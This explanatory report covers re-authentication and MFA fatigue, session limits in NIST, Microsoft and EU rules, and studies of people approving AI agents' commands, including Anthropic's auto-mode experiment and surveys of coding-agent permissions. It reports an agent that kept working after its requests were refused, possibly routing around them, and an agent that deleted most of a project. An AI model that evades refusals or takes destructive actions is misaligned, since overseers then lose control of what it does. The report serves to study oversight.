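Repeated requests are still a valuable warning that somebody else probably has the password. Weinert recommends that organisations automatically make the user change it, which stops the requests. NIST still requires this kind of forced change.

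A password reset works only if the new password isn't a slight variation of the old one. After Cisco reset every employee's password, the attacker tried to get back in through people he thought had changed only a single character. He failed, but the same habit of making small changes let Zhang and colleagues guess many new passwords at the University of North Carolina.

#### Phishing-resistant keys

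A phishing-resistant security key removes the sign-in request. It holds a separate secret for each website and uses it only when the browser reports that site's genuine address. An attacker who types a user's password on his own computer can't send a request to her phone, and he would need the key at his computer to sign in. If he lures her to a fake page, the key won't log her in to the real site because the address is wrong. She never has to judge whether a request is genuine, so she can't approve a false one out of habit or exhaustion.

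Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) lists phishing-resistant authentication among the best safeguards against attacks, along with passkeys, which work similarly but usually store the secret on a phone or computer.

A caller can still target the administrators who register new devices. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom* reports that attacks in which criminals get their own devices registered rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering the devices. If an administrator registers an attacker's key to an employee's account, the attacker has a second factor that works every time without sending a request to the employee's phone.

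## How often standards and products ask people to authenticate again

A phishing-resistant key protects the login but not the session that follows. After the accounts clerk logs in, her browser keeps a session secret, usually in a small file called a cookie, and sends it with every request so that she does not have to authenticate for each page. Somebody who sits down at her open laptop or copies the cookie can act as her without the key. Ending the session limits how long they can do so, but she then has to authenticate again.

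An inactivity limit ends a session when the user has done nothing for a set time, and an overall limit ends it after a set time regardless of activity. The table compares the main limits in force and the evidence given for each.

| Rule | When it asks again | Threat it mainly limits | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, level 1 | 30 days overall | Stolen session | None |
| NIST, level 2 | 1 hour inactive, 24 hours overall | Unattended device, stolen session | None |
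| NIST, level 3 | 15 minutes inactive, 12 hours overall | Unattended device, stolen session | None |
| Microsoft Entra ID, default | 90 days, rolling | Forgotten session | Unpublished research |
| sudo, default | 5 minutes | Unattended terminal | None |
| EU, logged in to a bank | 5 minutes inactive | Unattended device | None |
| EU, viewing an account | 180 days | Continued access by a fraudster | Customer losses under the 90-day rule |
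| EU, contactless card | €150 or five payments | Stolen card | None |

### NIST's three levels

*Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of NIST's 2025 guidelines, defines three levels according to how much certainty a service needs about who is logged in. Level 1 accepts a password alone, level 2 requires two factors, and level 3 requires a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off its device. Services at every level must limit how long users can stay logged in before authenticating again. The chapter recommends a maximum of 30 days at level 1 and 24 hours at level 2, and requires a maximum of 12 hours at level 3. It also recommends limits on inactivity but does not require them.

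These limits seem to be based more on convention than on measurement. An earlier NIST draft, in a copy kept by OpenID Foundation Japan, set two mandatory limits at level 2, one of 12 hours and one of 30 minutes. Okta (2024), which sells login software, told its customers that the 30-minute limit was NIST's rule. NIST has since doubled both limits and cites no evidence alongside the new ones.

Someone who works an eight-hour day has to log in fully about once each morning, whether the overall limit is 12 hours or 24. The inactivity limit determines how often they get interrupted, as NIST's own staff found with their 15-minute screen lock. At level 2, NIST lets people return after inactivity with just a password or a fingerprint, provided the overall limit has not passed.

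NIST's *Session Management* says the purpose of asking users to authenticate again is to confirm that they have not walked away without logging out. That is a good reason for an inactivity limit but a weak one for a limit on total session length, because someone who has been typing all day has not left. An overall limit makes more sense as a defense against stolen sessions. NIST allows longer limits when the session secret is tied to one device, so that a thief cannot use it on another. It also acknowledges that people who must continually present credentials will look for workarounds, such as having software remember the PIN that unlocks a key.

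### Microsoft's 90 days and sudo's five minutes

Microsoft's Entra ID, the login system behind Microsoft 365, has a much more relaxed default. It asks people to sign in again after a rolling 90 days. In Office programs the 90 days run from the last use, so someone who opens them every week may never see a request. Microsoft's principle is to ask again only when something about the session's security has changed, so the session ends early if the user changes her password, an administrator disables her account or her device stops meeting the company's security rules.

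Microsoft argues that asking people to authenticate often can backfire, because people who are used to entering their credentials without thinking may also enter them into an attacker's prompt. It says its research shows that the recommended settings are right for most customers, but it does not describe the research.

Administrators can set shorter limits, and the strictest one applies. An option that remembers a person's second factor for 14 days therefore unexpectedly increases requests from Office programs, which would otherwise wait 90 days.

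A one-hour limit can produce even stranger timing. Suppose the clerk signs in at 9:00, locks her computer at 9:30 and unlocks it at 9:45. Unlocking can count as a fresh sign-in, but Entra ID records this only every four hours, so she has to sign in again at 10:00, fifteen minutes after unlocking the computer. If she had stayed away until 13:45, the unlock would have counted and the next request would have come at 14:45. Nobody could work this out from the screen. People learn not to expect a reason for such requests, as with the unexplained pop-ups in the NIST diaries.

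Software developers often have to authenticate again after a much shorter interval. On Linux and Mac computers, they type "sudo" before a command that needs administrator rights and then enter their password. By default, sudo accepts further commands from the same terminal window for five minutes without asking again. Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, allow fifteen minutes. An administrator can set the interval to zero, so that sudo asks every time.

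The threefold difference between the defaults suggests that nobody has good evidence for either. The time limit protects an unattended terminal, but until it expires, any script the user starts in that terminal can also use sudo without the user authenticating again.

### European payment rules

EU law's default is the opposite of Microsoft's. Unless an exemption allows a longer interval, a bank must apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, every time a customer opens her account online, makes an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud.

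EU payment rules allow a logged-in customer to be inactive for no more than five minutes. The European Banking Authority's *Secure corporate payment processes and protocols and inactivity time period* answers a question from Hungary's central bank, which had found a provider allowing 20 minutes under an exemption for corporate payments. The authority replied that the provider could do this only if other security measures made up for the longer period. An accounts clerk who spends six minutes reading a contract will therefore usually be logged out of the bank, although NIST's strictest level would allow her 15 minutes.

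#### From 90 to 180 days

People who only look at their balance and recent transactions can go much longer without authenticating again. Many check them through a third-party service, such as bookkeeping software that collects data from several banks. Until 2023, a bank could let these customers in without strong authentication for up to 90 days at a time. Some banks required it more often, and others every time. Even if every bank waited the full 90 days, a customer with accounts at five banks had to renew about 20 times a year, often on different dates.

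The interval became 180 days on 25 July 2023, according to Financial Institutions News' *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022). Banks must now apply the exemption to access through a third-party service unless they have documented reasons to suspect fraud.

The EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) includes figures on how repeated authentication affects behaviour, which are rare in this area. One trade association of third-party services reported that its members typically lost 20% to 40% of their customers at every 90-day renewal. Another put the loss at up to 50%, and a third at between 13% and 65%, depending on the business. If a service loses 20% of its customers at each renewal, it keeps 41% of them after a year of 90-day renewals (0.8⁴) and 64% after a year of 180-day renewals (0.8²). If it loses 40% each time, it keeps 13% and 36% respectively.

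These figures came from businesses that wanted the rule changed, and they have no comparison group. The European Banking Federation's *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* objects that customers may leave because they no longer want the service. If so, the renewal is only the moment when they stop, and halving the number of renewals would delay the departures without preventing many of them. The 64% would then be too optimistic.

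There is less evidence on fraud. The EBA called the added risk "insignificant", while the EBF argued that a fraudster could look at an account repeatedly for up to 180 days and use what they learned to impersonate the bank. This is a real danger because callers already pose as help desks, but neither organization gave fraud figures. The EBA's own advisory group of banking stakeholders complained that the EBA had not presented concrete evidence for a change.

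In the United Kingdom, by contrast, Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* reports that customers now only choose "yes" or "no" every 90 days. This is easier than proving their identity again, but people can answer the question by reflex. The EU intends to keep its 180-day period for third-party access in new payment rules, according to SZA's *In a Nutshell* (2026). Those rules are expected to apply from the first half of 2028, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

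#### Contactless cards

Contactless payments are limited by amount and number rather than by time. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the payment rules, lets a shopper make contactless payments of up to €50 each without a PIN until they total more than €150 since the last full authentication. The EBA also describes an alternative limit of five payments.

A five-payment limit interrupts someone who buys a €3 coffee every day more often than a €150 limit does, because they reach five payments within a week but need 50 coffees to reach €150. It also lets a thief who spends €50 at a time spend more, about €250 compared with about €150 under the limit by amount.

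### What a shorter session can stop

Shortening an inactivity limit helps when someone leaves a device unattended. Suppose the clerk goes to lunch for an hour without locking her laptop, and a dishonest visitor is equally likely to pass her desk at any moment. With a one-hour limit, he can always get into the account. His chance falls to one in four with a 15-minute limit and one in twelve with the bank's five-minute limit.

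Ending sessions sooner may not help when a session is stolen. Malware copies the clerk's email cookie at ten in the morning, and the thief starts using it within a minute. By ten past, he has downloaded her mailbox and set up a rule that forwards new messages to him, so it makes no difference whether the session was due to end after one hour or twenty-four. An inactivity limit does not stop him either, because his own activity resets the timer. When the session ends, she logs in again and the rule keeps forwarding her mail to him.

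An overall limit does help against slower thieves. If a stolen cookie takes three days to reach a buyer, it will have expired under a 24-hour limit, but under a 30-day limit it will have expired only if it was stolen in the last three days of the session, or about one time in ten. Cutting the limit from 30 days to one therefore helps a good deal against thieves who sell cookies, while cutting it from 24 hours to 12 helps much less.

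Overall limits also end the sessions of employees who have lost their right to access. When an administrator disables a dismissed employee's account, her session with the company's central login may end, but NIST points out that each application manages its own session separately. She might stay logged in to the expenses tool until that tool's own limit expires. Expiry can also have little effect, because if the tool's session ends while the central login is still active, the central login can sign a user back in without requiring her to authenticate again.

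### The dispute over short sessions

The Okta white paper recommends regular re-authentication because a maximum session length reduces the risk of hijacking. Time limits also work when nobody has noticed a problem, which is another reason for administrators to like them. Microsoft's approach depends on somebody changing a password, disabling an account or detecting a bad device. If none of these happens, a 90-day rolling session can last a very long time.

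*Pragmatic and Practical Security is Better than Hard-line Security* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2023) objects that asking for sign-ins too often can be "extraordinarily disruptive". Microsoft worries that frequent requests could train people to hand over their credentials. This objection is more interesting because it implies that the requests could reduce security as well as productivity.

That worry is plausible but largely untested. Karlof and colleagues' work on challenge questions comes closest to testing it, and found evidence that conditioning made people easier to fool. Nobody seems to have compared whether people are more likely to type their password into a fake page after months of signing in daily than after months of signing in quarterly.

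The worry that shorter sessions increase phishing risk applies mainly to passwords and codes. A company that uses phishing-resistant keys can shorten its sessions without adding much of that risk, though its employees will still resent the interruptions.

### Asking because of the time, the action or the risk

A time trigger requires people to authenticate again when a time limit expires, whatever they are doing. An action trigger does so when they are about to take a certain action, such as sending money, and a risk trigger does so when something looks unusual, such as a login from a new country.

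In Entra ID, administrators can require re-authentication "every time" for sensitive actions, such as taking on administrator rights. Tenable's *Ensure sign-in frequency for Intune Enrollment is set to 'Every time'* recommends this for enrolling a new device, because a thief with stolen credentials could otherwise enrol his own device and keep his access. The attacker at Cisco similarly registered his own devices as second factors.

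Microsoft's "Every time" setting limits authentication requests to one every five minutes, so someone who performed 20 sensitive actions in 20 minutes would face four or five requests. Microsoft also advises administrators to apply the setting to few applications, to avoid MFA fatigue. An organisation that wants users to authenticate separately for each action has to build the check into the action itself.

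Systems use risk triggers to avoid asking for extra proof at ordinary logins. Suppose one login in 100,000 is an attack, and the system asks for extra proof in 90% of attacks and 2% of genuine logins. It would make about 2,000 requests per 100,000 logins, 98% fewer than if it always asked, but only about one request in 2,200 would concern an attack. The rarity of attacks among the requests does little harm if the extra proof is a code sent to the owner, since the attacker doesn't have it. With a plain push approval, the owner still has to notice that the login is not hers.

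Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), banks can skip strong authentication for payments that look low-risk, up to amounts that depend on their fraud rates. Banks must monitor those rates, and regulators can use them to revise the thresholds. None of the time limits in the table is linked to measured results in this way.

#### Studies with users

In a laboratory study of 65 people, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (*More Than Just Good Passwords?*, 2020) compared risk-based login, password-only login and login that always required a second factor. Participants found risk-based login more usable than always using a second factor. They thought it was more secure than a password alone, and about as secure as always using a second factor for many kinds of website. The study measured perceptions, so it does not show how secure each method actually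 was.

The way a system asks also affects how users respond. In *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020), Wiefling and colleagues tested three kinds of email request on 592 people. They found that re-authentication could be made faster without seeming less secure, but that emailed links made first-time users more anxious than codes did. Rare requests attract attention partly because they are unfamiliar, which can also make a genuine request look like an attack.

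A later study by the group, *What's in Score for Website Users?* (2021), followed 780 users of a real online service for 1.8 years. Small changes in how risk-based login was configured greatly affected both security and usability, so a company can't assume the system will be unobtrusive just because it was elsewhere.

Phones that use behaviour to check whether the user is still the owner may ask for proof at any time, often in the middle of a task. In *Ask Me Again But Don't Annoy Me*, Agarwal, Khan and Hengartner (2016) had 30 participants try prompts with more or less transparent backgrounds. Some prompts appeared only after a short delay, which participants used to finish what they were doing. Participants generally preferred a solid background for sensitive apps, such as banking, and more convenient versions for less sensitive apps or at home.

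The different prompts did not measurably affect how well participants did their tasks, though 30 people are too few to rule out a small effect. The study also did not test whether participants would notice a false request. Still, advance notice is easy to provide, and NIST permits services to warn users before a session ends. It best suits prompts triggered by elapsed time, because users can finish what they are doing first. A payment has to wait for approval anyway, so there is no other task to finish.

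### Tying the approval to the payment

On its own, the fingerprint that the clerk gives before a payment would fit any payment. EU law addresses this with dynamic linking, which ties the approval to one amount and one payee:

1. The bank shows the clerk the payee and the amount.
2. She authenticates, and the system generates a code that is valid only for those details.
3. Before sending the money, the bank checks that the code matches the payment.
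4. If anyone has changed the payee or the amount in the meantime, the code is invalid and the payment fails.

When the final amount is unknown, the approval covers the maximum the clerk agreed to. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees, so she could approve her 20 daily payments with one fingerprint. That removes 19 interruptions, but she then has to check 20 suppliers on one screen.

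Dynamic linking only partly protects a careless clerk. If malware changes the supplier's account after she approves the payment, the code will no longer match, which exposes the change even if she read nothing. If malware changes the account before she approves it, the bank's screen will show the thief's account and the code will match, so she has to compare the screen with the invoice. If the thief also forged the invoice, the two will agree, and she would have to phone the supplier to find out.

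## Studies of people approving the actions of AI agents

Research on how people oversee AI agents deals almost entirely with permission prompts, which people usually answer with a click, without proving their identity.

No study appears to have made people authenticate repeatedly for an agent's actions, although designs for doing so exist. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one in which a person first signs a list of what the agent may do. Routine actions then go ahead without a prompt. For a high-risk action, such as publishing a software package, the person's own device shows a summary, and her passkey signs a code computed from that action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another. This resembles the dynamic linking of payments. Ganesan has not built the full system, and writes that user studies are needed to find out whether people review such requests carefully. *Oversight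 Has a Capacity* (2026) models how oversight first improves and then worsens as an agent asks for approval more often, but its human reviewers are simulated.

Studies of permission prompts are the nearest substitute. Permission prompts resemble step-up authentication more closely than login requests do, because the overseer has to judge an action whose details change each time. But clicking takes less effort than scanning a fingerprint or entering a code, so the results may not carry over exactly.

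### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and until recently it asked permission for most of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study and worked in an environment set up for the test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

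Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The size of that drop is plausible. In the three-week app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, each warning with a fixed design reduced the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7%. Fifty such reductions would lower a catch rate of 17% to 5%. The close match is probably partly luck, since Anthropic does not define "early" and the two groups were doing very different tasks. Still, both experiments point to a decline over dozens of prompts.

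However, the decline explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would still have caught only about 17% of the commands overall, rather than 13.6%.

Some testers may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts from using agents before. Others may not have understood the commands. Expectations probably mattered too. Unlike the app-store students, who did far better, the testers were not told what to refuse and each saw only one planted command.

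#### Who had seen fifty prompts

The 5% figure could also reflect differences between testers. Anthropic says that the dangerous command came partway through the session, but not whether its position was random. Suppose half the testers read every prompt, the other half read none, and the command always appears half an hour in. By then, the testers who read the prompts have got through 20 and the others 60. All the refusals would come from testers who had seen few prompts, even though nobody's attention had changed.

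Putting the command at a random point would reduce this problem but might not remove it, because slow readers could finish the session before reaching their fiftieth prompt. Comparing testers who worked at a similar pace would be a better check.

The 5% also comes from a fairly small group. If every tester was in either the early group (17%) or the late group (5%), the late group must have had about 300 people for the overall rate to be 13.6%. If there was also a middle group, the late group would have been smaller. The 5% therefore represents at most about 15 refusals.

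#### What the testers stood to lose

The best reason to think that 13.6% is too low for real work is that the testers had none of their own files, customers or money at risk. A programmer may approve a command that would wipe a test machine because she doesn't care about the machine, but she might well stop if it were her own laptop.

Other features of the experiment may have led the testers to catch more dangerous commands than they would in ordinary work. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, although if they thought the study was about their coding, they may have hurried through the prompts. Dangerous commands are also presumably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, which should make them harder to catch. It isn't possible to say which of these effects is larger.

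#### A company testing its own product

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous, which removes most prompts. Given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding all 1,053 testers to auto mode would have raised its catch rate to 89.6%.

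That comparison depends heavily on the choice of commands, and the article neither lists them nor explains who chose them. A list of commands that auto mode was built to block would overstate its performance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at the company. In each case an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught at least some of them. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

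The company's interest is more of a reason to question the study's design and what went unpublished, such as how often testers refused harmless commands, than to doubt the 13.6% figure. An outside vendor counted the approvals, which are easy to count. Software developer Simon Willison was persuaded that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's related claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

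Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users had something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

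### Permissions that people stop reviewing

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in ordinary use. By August, the figure was 97%.

Neither article explains how the company counted, so a change in method could explain the rise in the approval rate. Agents may also have improved and proposed fewer bad commands. But the users most tired of prompts tend to turn them off, which removes their automatic approvals from the count. That should have lowered the rate, so the rise is a little more worrying than it looks.

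Many users had granted permissions that covered almost everything. As of June 2026, Anthropic found the following among users of the command-line version and in their sessions:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active users |
| Had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
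| Started with prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Most of the rules were very broad. Some allowed any shell command, and many more allowed any program written in Python or a similar language. Allowing any Python program is nearly the same as allowing everything, since such a program can delete files or send them over the internet. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

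These users looked for a way to avoid the demand, like the NIST employee who was tempted by a mouse jiggler. This suggests fatigue more than habituation.

Turning prompts off carries little risk when an agent is confined to a machine with nothing valuable on it, and the article does not report how many of the 25% of sessions ran on such machines. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier company study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Another possible explanation is therefore that some people switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

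Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. In one case, a user disabled the protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project. The reports show that some people lost work after giving up a protection that would have made them look first, but they don't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

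*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that existing products reduce prompts either by letting more actions run unchecked or by relying on someone having set up a confined environment correctly. A narrower standing permission would leave fewer actions unchecked. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) offered people permissions limited to, for instance, one folder or one email recipient. The 16 participants granted these 3.5 times as often as they granted permission for a whole tool in the ordinary interface. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured what people chose and preferred, not whether they caught more harmful actions.

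### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate does not prove it, because most prompts deserve approval. Anthropic says that most are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose two programmers each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for harmful commands, and each refuses 30. The first reads every prompt. She refuses all 10 harmful commands and 20 harmless ones that she didn't want, perhaps because the agent was about to edit the wrong file. The second refuses 30 harmless commands because they come at a bad moment, and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first programmer's catch rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

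More generally, if *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless prompts that a person refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*.

With *h* at 1% and an approval rate of 97%, *f* must be 2.0% if the catch rate is 100%, and 3.0% if it is zero. A reviewer who catches every harmful command and one who catches none can therefore have the same approval rate if they differ by one percentage point in how often they turn down harmless commands.

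The approval rate is evidence of careless approval only if harmful prompts are common. If 10% of prompts were harmful, someone who refused 3% of all prompts could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. Nobody has published the share of Claude Code prompts that are harmful.

For comparison, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff in the March tests. Its approval rate must have been well above 97%, but that does not show that it was not checking.

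Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they clearly do not approve whatever the agent puts in front of them. But there are many reasons to want a job done differently from how a plan proposes, so the right rejection rate for plans is surely much higher than for commands that carry out work the user has already requested. Some of the gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands probably comes from people reading plans more carefully, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages.

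### Fewer prompts and more approvals

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that, in one setting, showing people fewer prompts made them less careful with the rest, although the reverse would be expected if too many prompts wear people down. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

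One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight through and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and opening private information. For each kind, they could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

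| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts per person that went beyond the request | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Share of those excessive prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all excessive actions that the person or a rule blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

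The times per prompt are calculated from the totals Yan reports. Both groups with fewer prompts spent longer on each one and still approved more of those they should have questioned. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in blocking remained statistically reliable between the rules group and the group asked to approve every action, but not between the rules group and the automated-review group.

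#### Which prompts the rules let through

The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the 40.3%, because participants in the rules group helped decide which prompts they would see. Someone who hated the idea of an assistant reading her messages could choose "never" and would then see no prompt to refuse. The remaining prompts went to people who were more open to the action, which raises the approval rate even if everyone is equally careful.

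Selection accounts for only an estimated 6 of the 26 percentage points between the two approval rates. There were seven excessive actions for each of the 35 participants, or 245 in total. Rules blocked 31 of these and automatically allowed 15, and participants approved 133 of the other 199, or 66.8%. Counting the blocked actions as refusals and the automatically allowed ones as approvals gives 148 out of 245, or 60.4%.

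An imbalance in recruitment does not seem to explain the rest either. Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. Without these later recruits, the gap in blocking was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points, although only 16 people remained in the rules group.

Participants who had set rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this because it did not record people's reasons. The rules decided very little in advance. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with anything the user wanted, but only 10 of the 35 chose it.

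#### How far this counts against showing fewer prompts

No group saw more than 18 prompts, and answering them took about two minutes. Attention can start to fall at the second exposure, but two minutes is far too short to produce the weariness of a working day, and Yan did not test for either effect. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that people notice less when prompts are frequent. Reducing the number of prompts from 200 a day to 20 may well help, even if reducing it from 18 to 11 in this experiment did not.

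Approving an excessive action is also not always a lapse. Nearly everybody let the assistant call the airport and confirm the flight, which most people would consider helpful, but only 21% of those who reviewed every action let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment concerned commands that nobody should approve, so it can't sensibly be compared with the 60% here.

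Some approvals do look like lapses. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions. Those in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for excessive actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but it seems unlikely that this happened so often in about ten minutes. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

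### What developers say about their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

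These figures are self-reported, and people tend not to notice habituation. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low. The 47.7% is more likely too high than too low, since few of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous command. Participants also volunteered, so people with strong views on permission prompts may be overrepresented.

The interviews are more useful for separating the reasons for careless approval. One developer read each request before answering but said, "This really is exhausting." This developer was fatigued but not yet careless. Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that eventually, the developer said, "I stopped caring." That sounds more like habituation, although this person was unusually aware of it.

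Time pressure is a third reason, and neither rest nor a new design would relieve it. A developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, letting the agent generate the code, and shipping it once it passed a test. Such a developer may be well rested and fully aware of the risk. Another developer objected that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". An employer that sets tight deadlines and also requires careful approval of every step makes conflicting demands, and usually the visible penalty is for missing the deadline.

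In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did the same when a request was unexpected. This would be a sensible way to use limited attention if developers did it in practice. But they have to look at a request to see that it is unusual, and a person who approves by default may not look.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool that learns from a user's past decisions could turn a temporary lapse into a standing permission. If a developer approves the same kind of command thirty times, the tool might offer to stop prompting, or simply stop, even though some of those approvals may have come from tiredness or a deadline. The objection applies less to tools that prompt the user to confirm a narrow rule, because confirming it is at least a separate decision, though a tired person can still make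 it with one click.

### Dangers that a prompt does not show

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps little if the prompt leaves out what matters. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script does. The user has to guess or open the file and read the code, which could take longer than doing the task by hand.

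A public browser game provides weak evidence of the same problem. Players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock, and in more than 40,000 runs they missed about one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved a command that ran an innocent-sounding script, even though the log above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. The game can't show how often developers miss threats at work, because about a third of its commands were threats, players knew to look for them, and nothing was at stake.

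People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not run the one check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Making these participants prove their identity would not have helped, since they were already paying attention.

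Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests when the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The developer could not tell whether it had found a permissible alternative or a way round the refusals. If an agent tries several routes to the same end, the overseer has to recognise and refuse each of them, so her chance of preventing the outcome is lower than her catch rate for a single prompt. If the agent made three independent attempts, an overseer with a catch rate of 80% per prompt, far better than any in Anthropic's experiment, would stop all three only about half the time.

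Human oversight can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents as they used websites, some of which contained dark patterns, designs meant to manipulate visitors into choices such as accepting a hidden charge. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they found the supervision mentally demanding, and they focused so much on the agent's path that they noticed less of the rest of the page.

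## How many step-up requests a person overseeing AI agents can answer with care

No study has established how many step-up requests an overseer can answer before she stops reading them, so any estimate has to rely on experiments on warnings and permission prompts. Suppose the accounts clerk oversees an AI agent that pays suppliers and needs her approval *n* times in a session. A share *h* of the requests is harmful, and if the *k*th request is harmful, she catches it with probability *cₖ*. Each answer takes her time *t*, and each harmful payment she approves costs the company *L*.

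If a harmful request is equally likely to come at any point, her chance of catching it is the average of her catch rates over the session:

*C*(*n*) = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*) / *n*.

Answering the requests takes her *n* × *t*, and the company can expect to lose *n* × *h* × (1 − *C*(*n*)) × *L* to payments she should have refused.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the clerk's catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% by the fiftieth request, then stays there. Those two figures are the early and late rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

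If an overseer answers 100 requests and one is harmful, she catches it about 8% of the time, because her catch rate averages 11% over the first fifty requests and 5% over the last fifty. If she answers only ten requests and one is harmful, she catches it about 16% of the time, because her catch rate has fallen only to about 15% by the last request.

Asking a tenth as often therefore doubles her chance of stopping the payment, but she still approves it five times out of six. Even if the agent asked her only once, she would catch a harmful request just 17% of the time, because people rarely read the prompt even at the start.

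Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 agent actions each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the harmful actions and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Other volunteers saw a prompt that also showed the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a short statement of the action's overall effect. They refused 76% of the harmful actions and took a median of 33 seconds.

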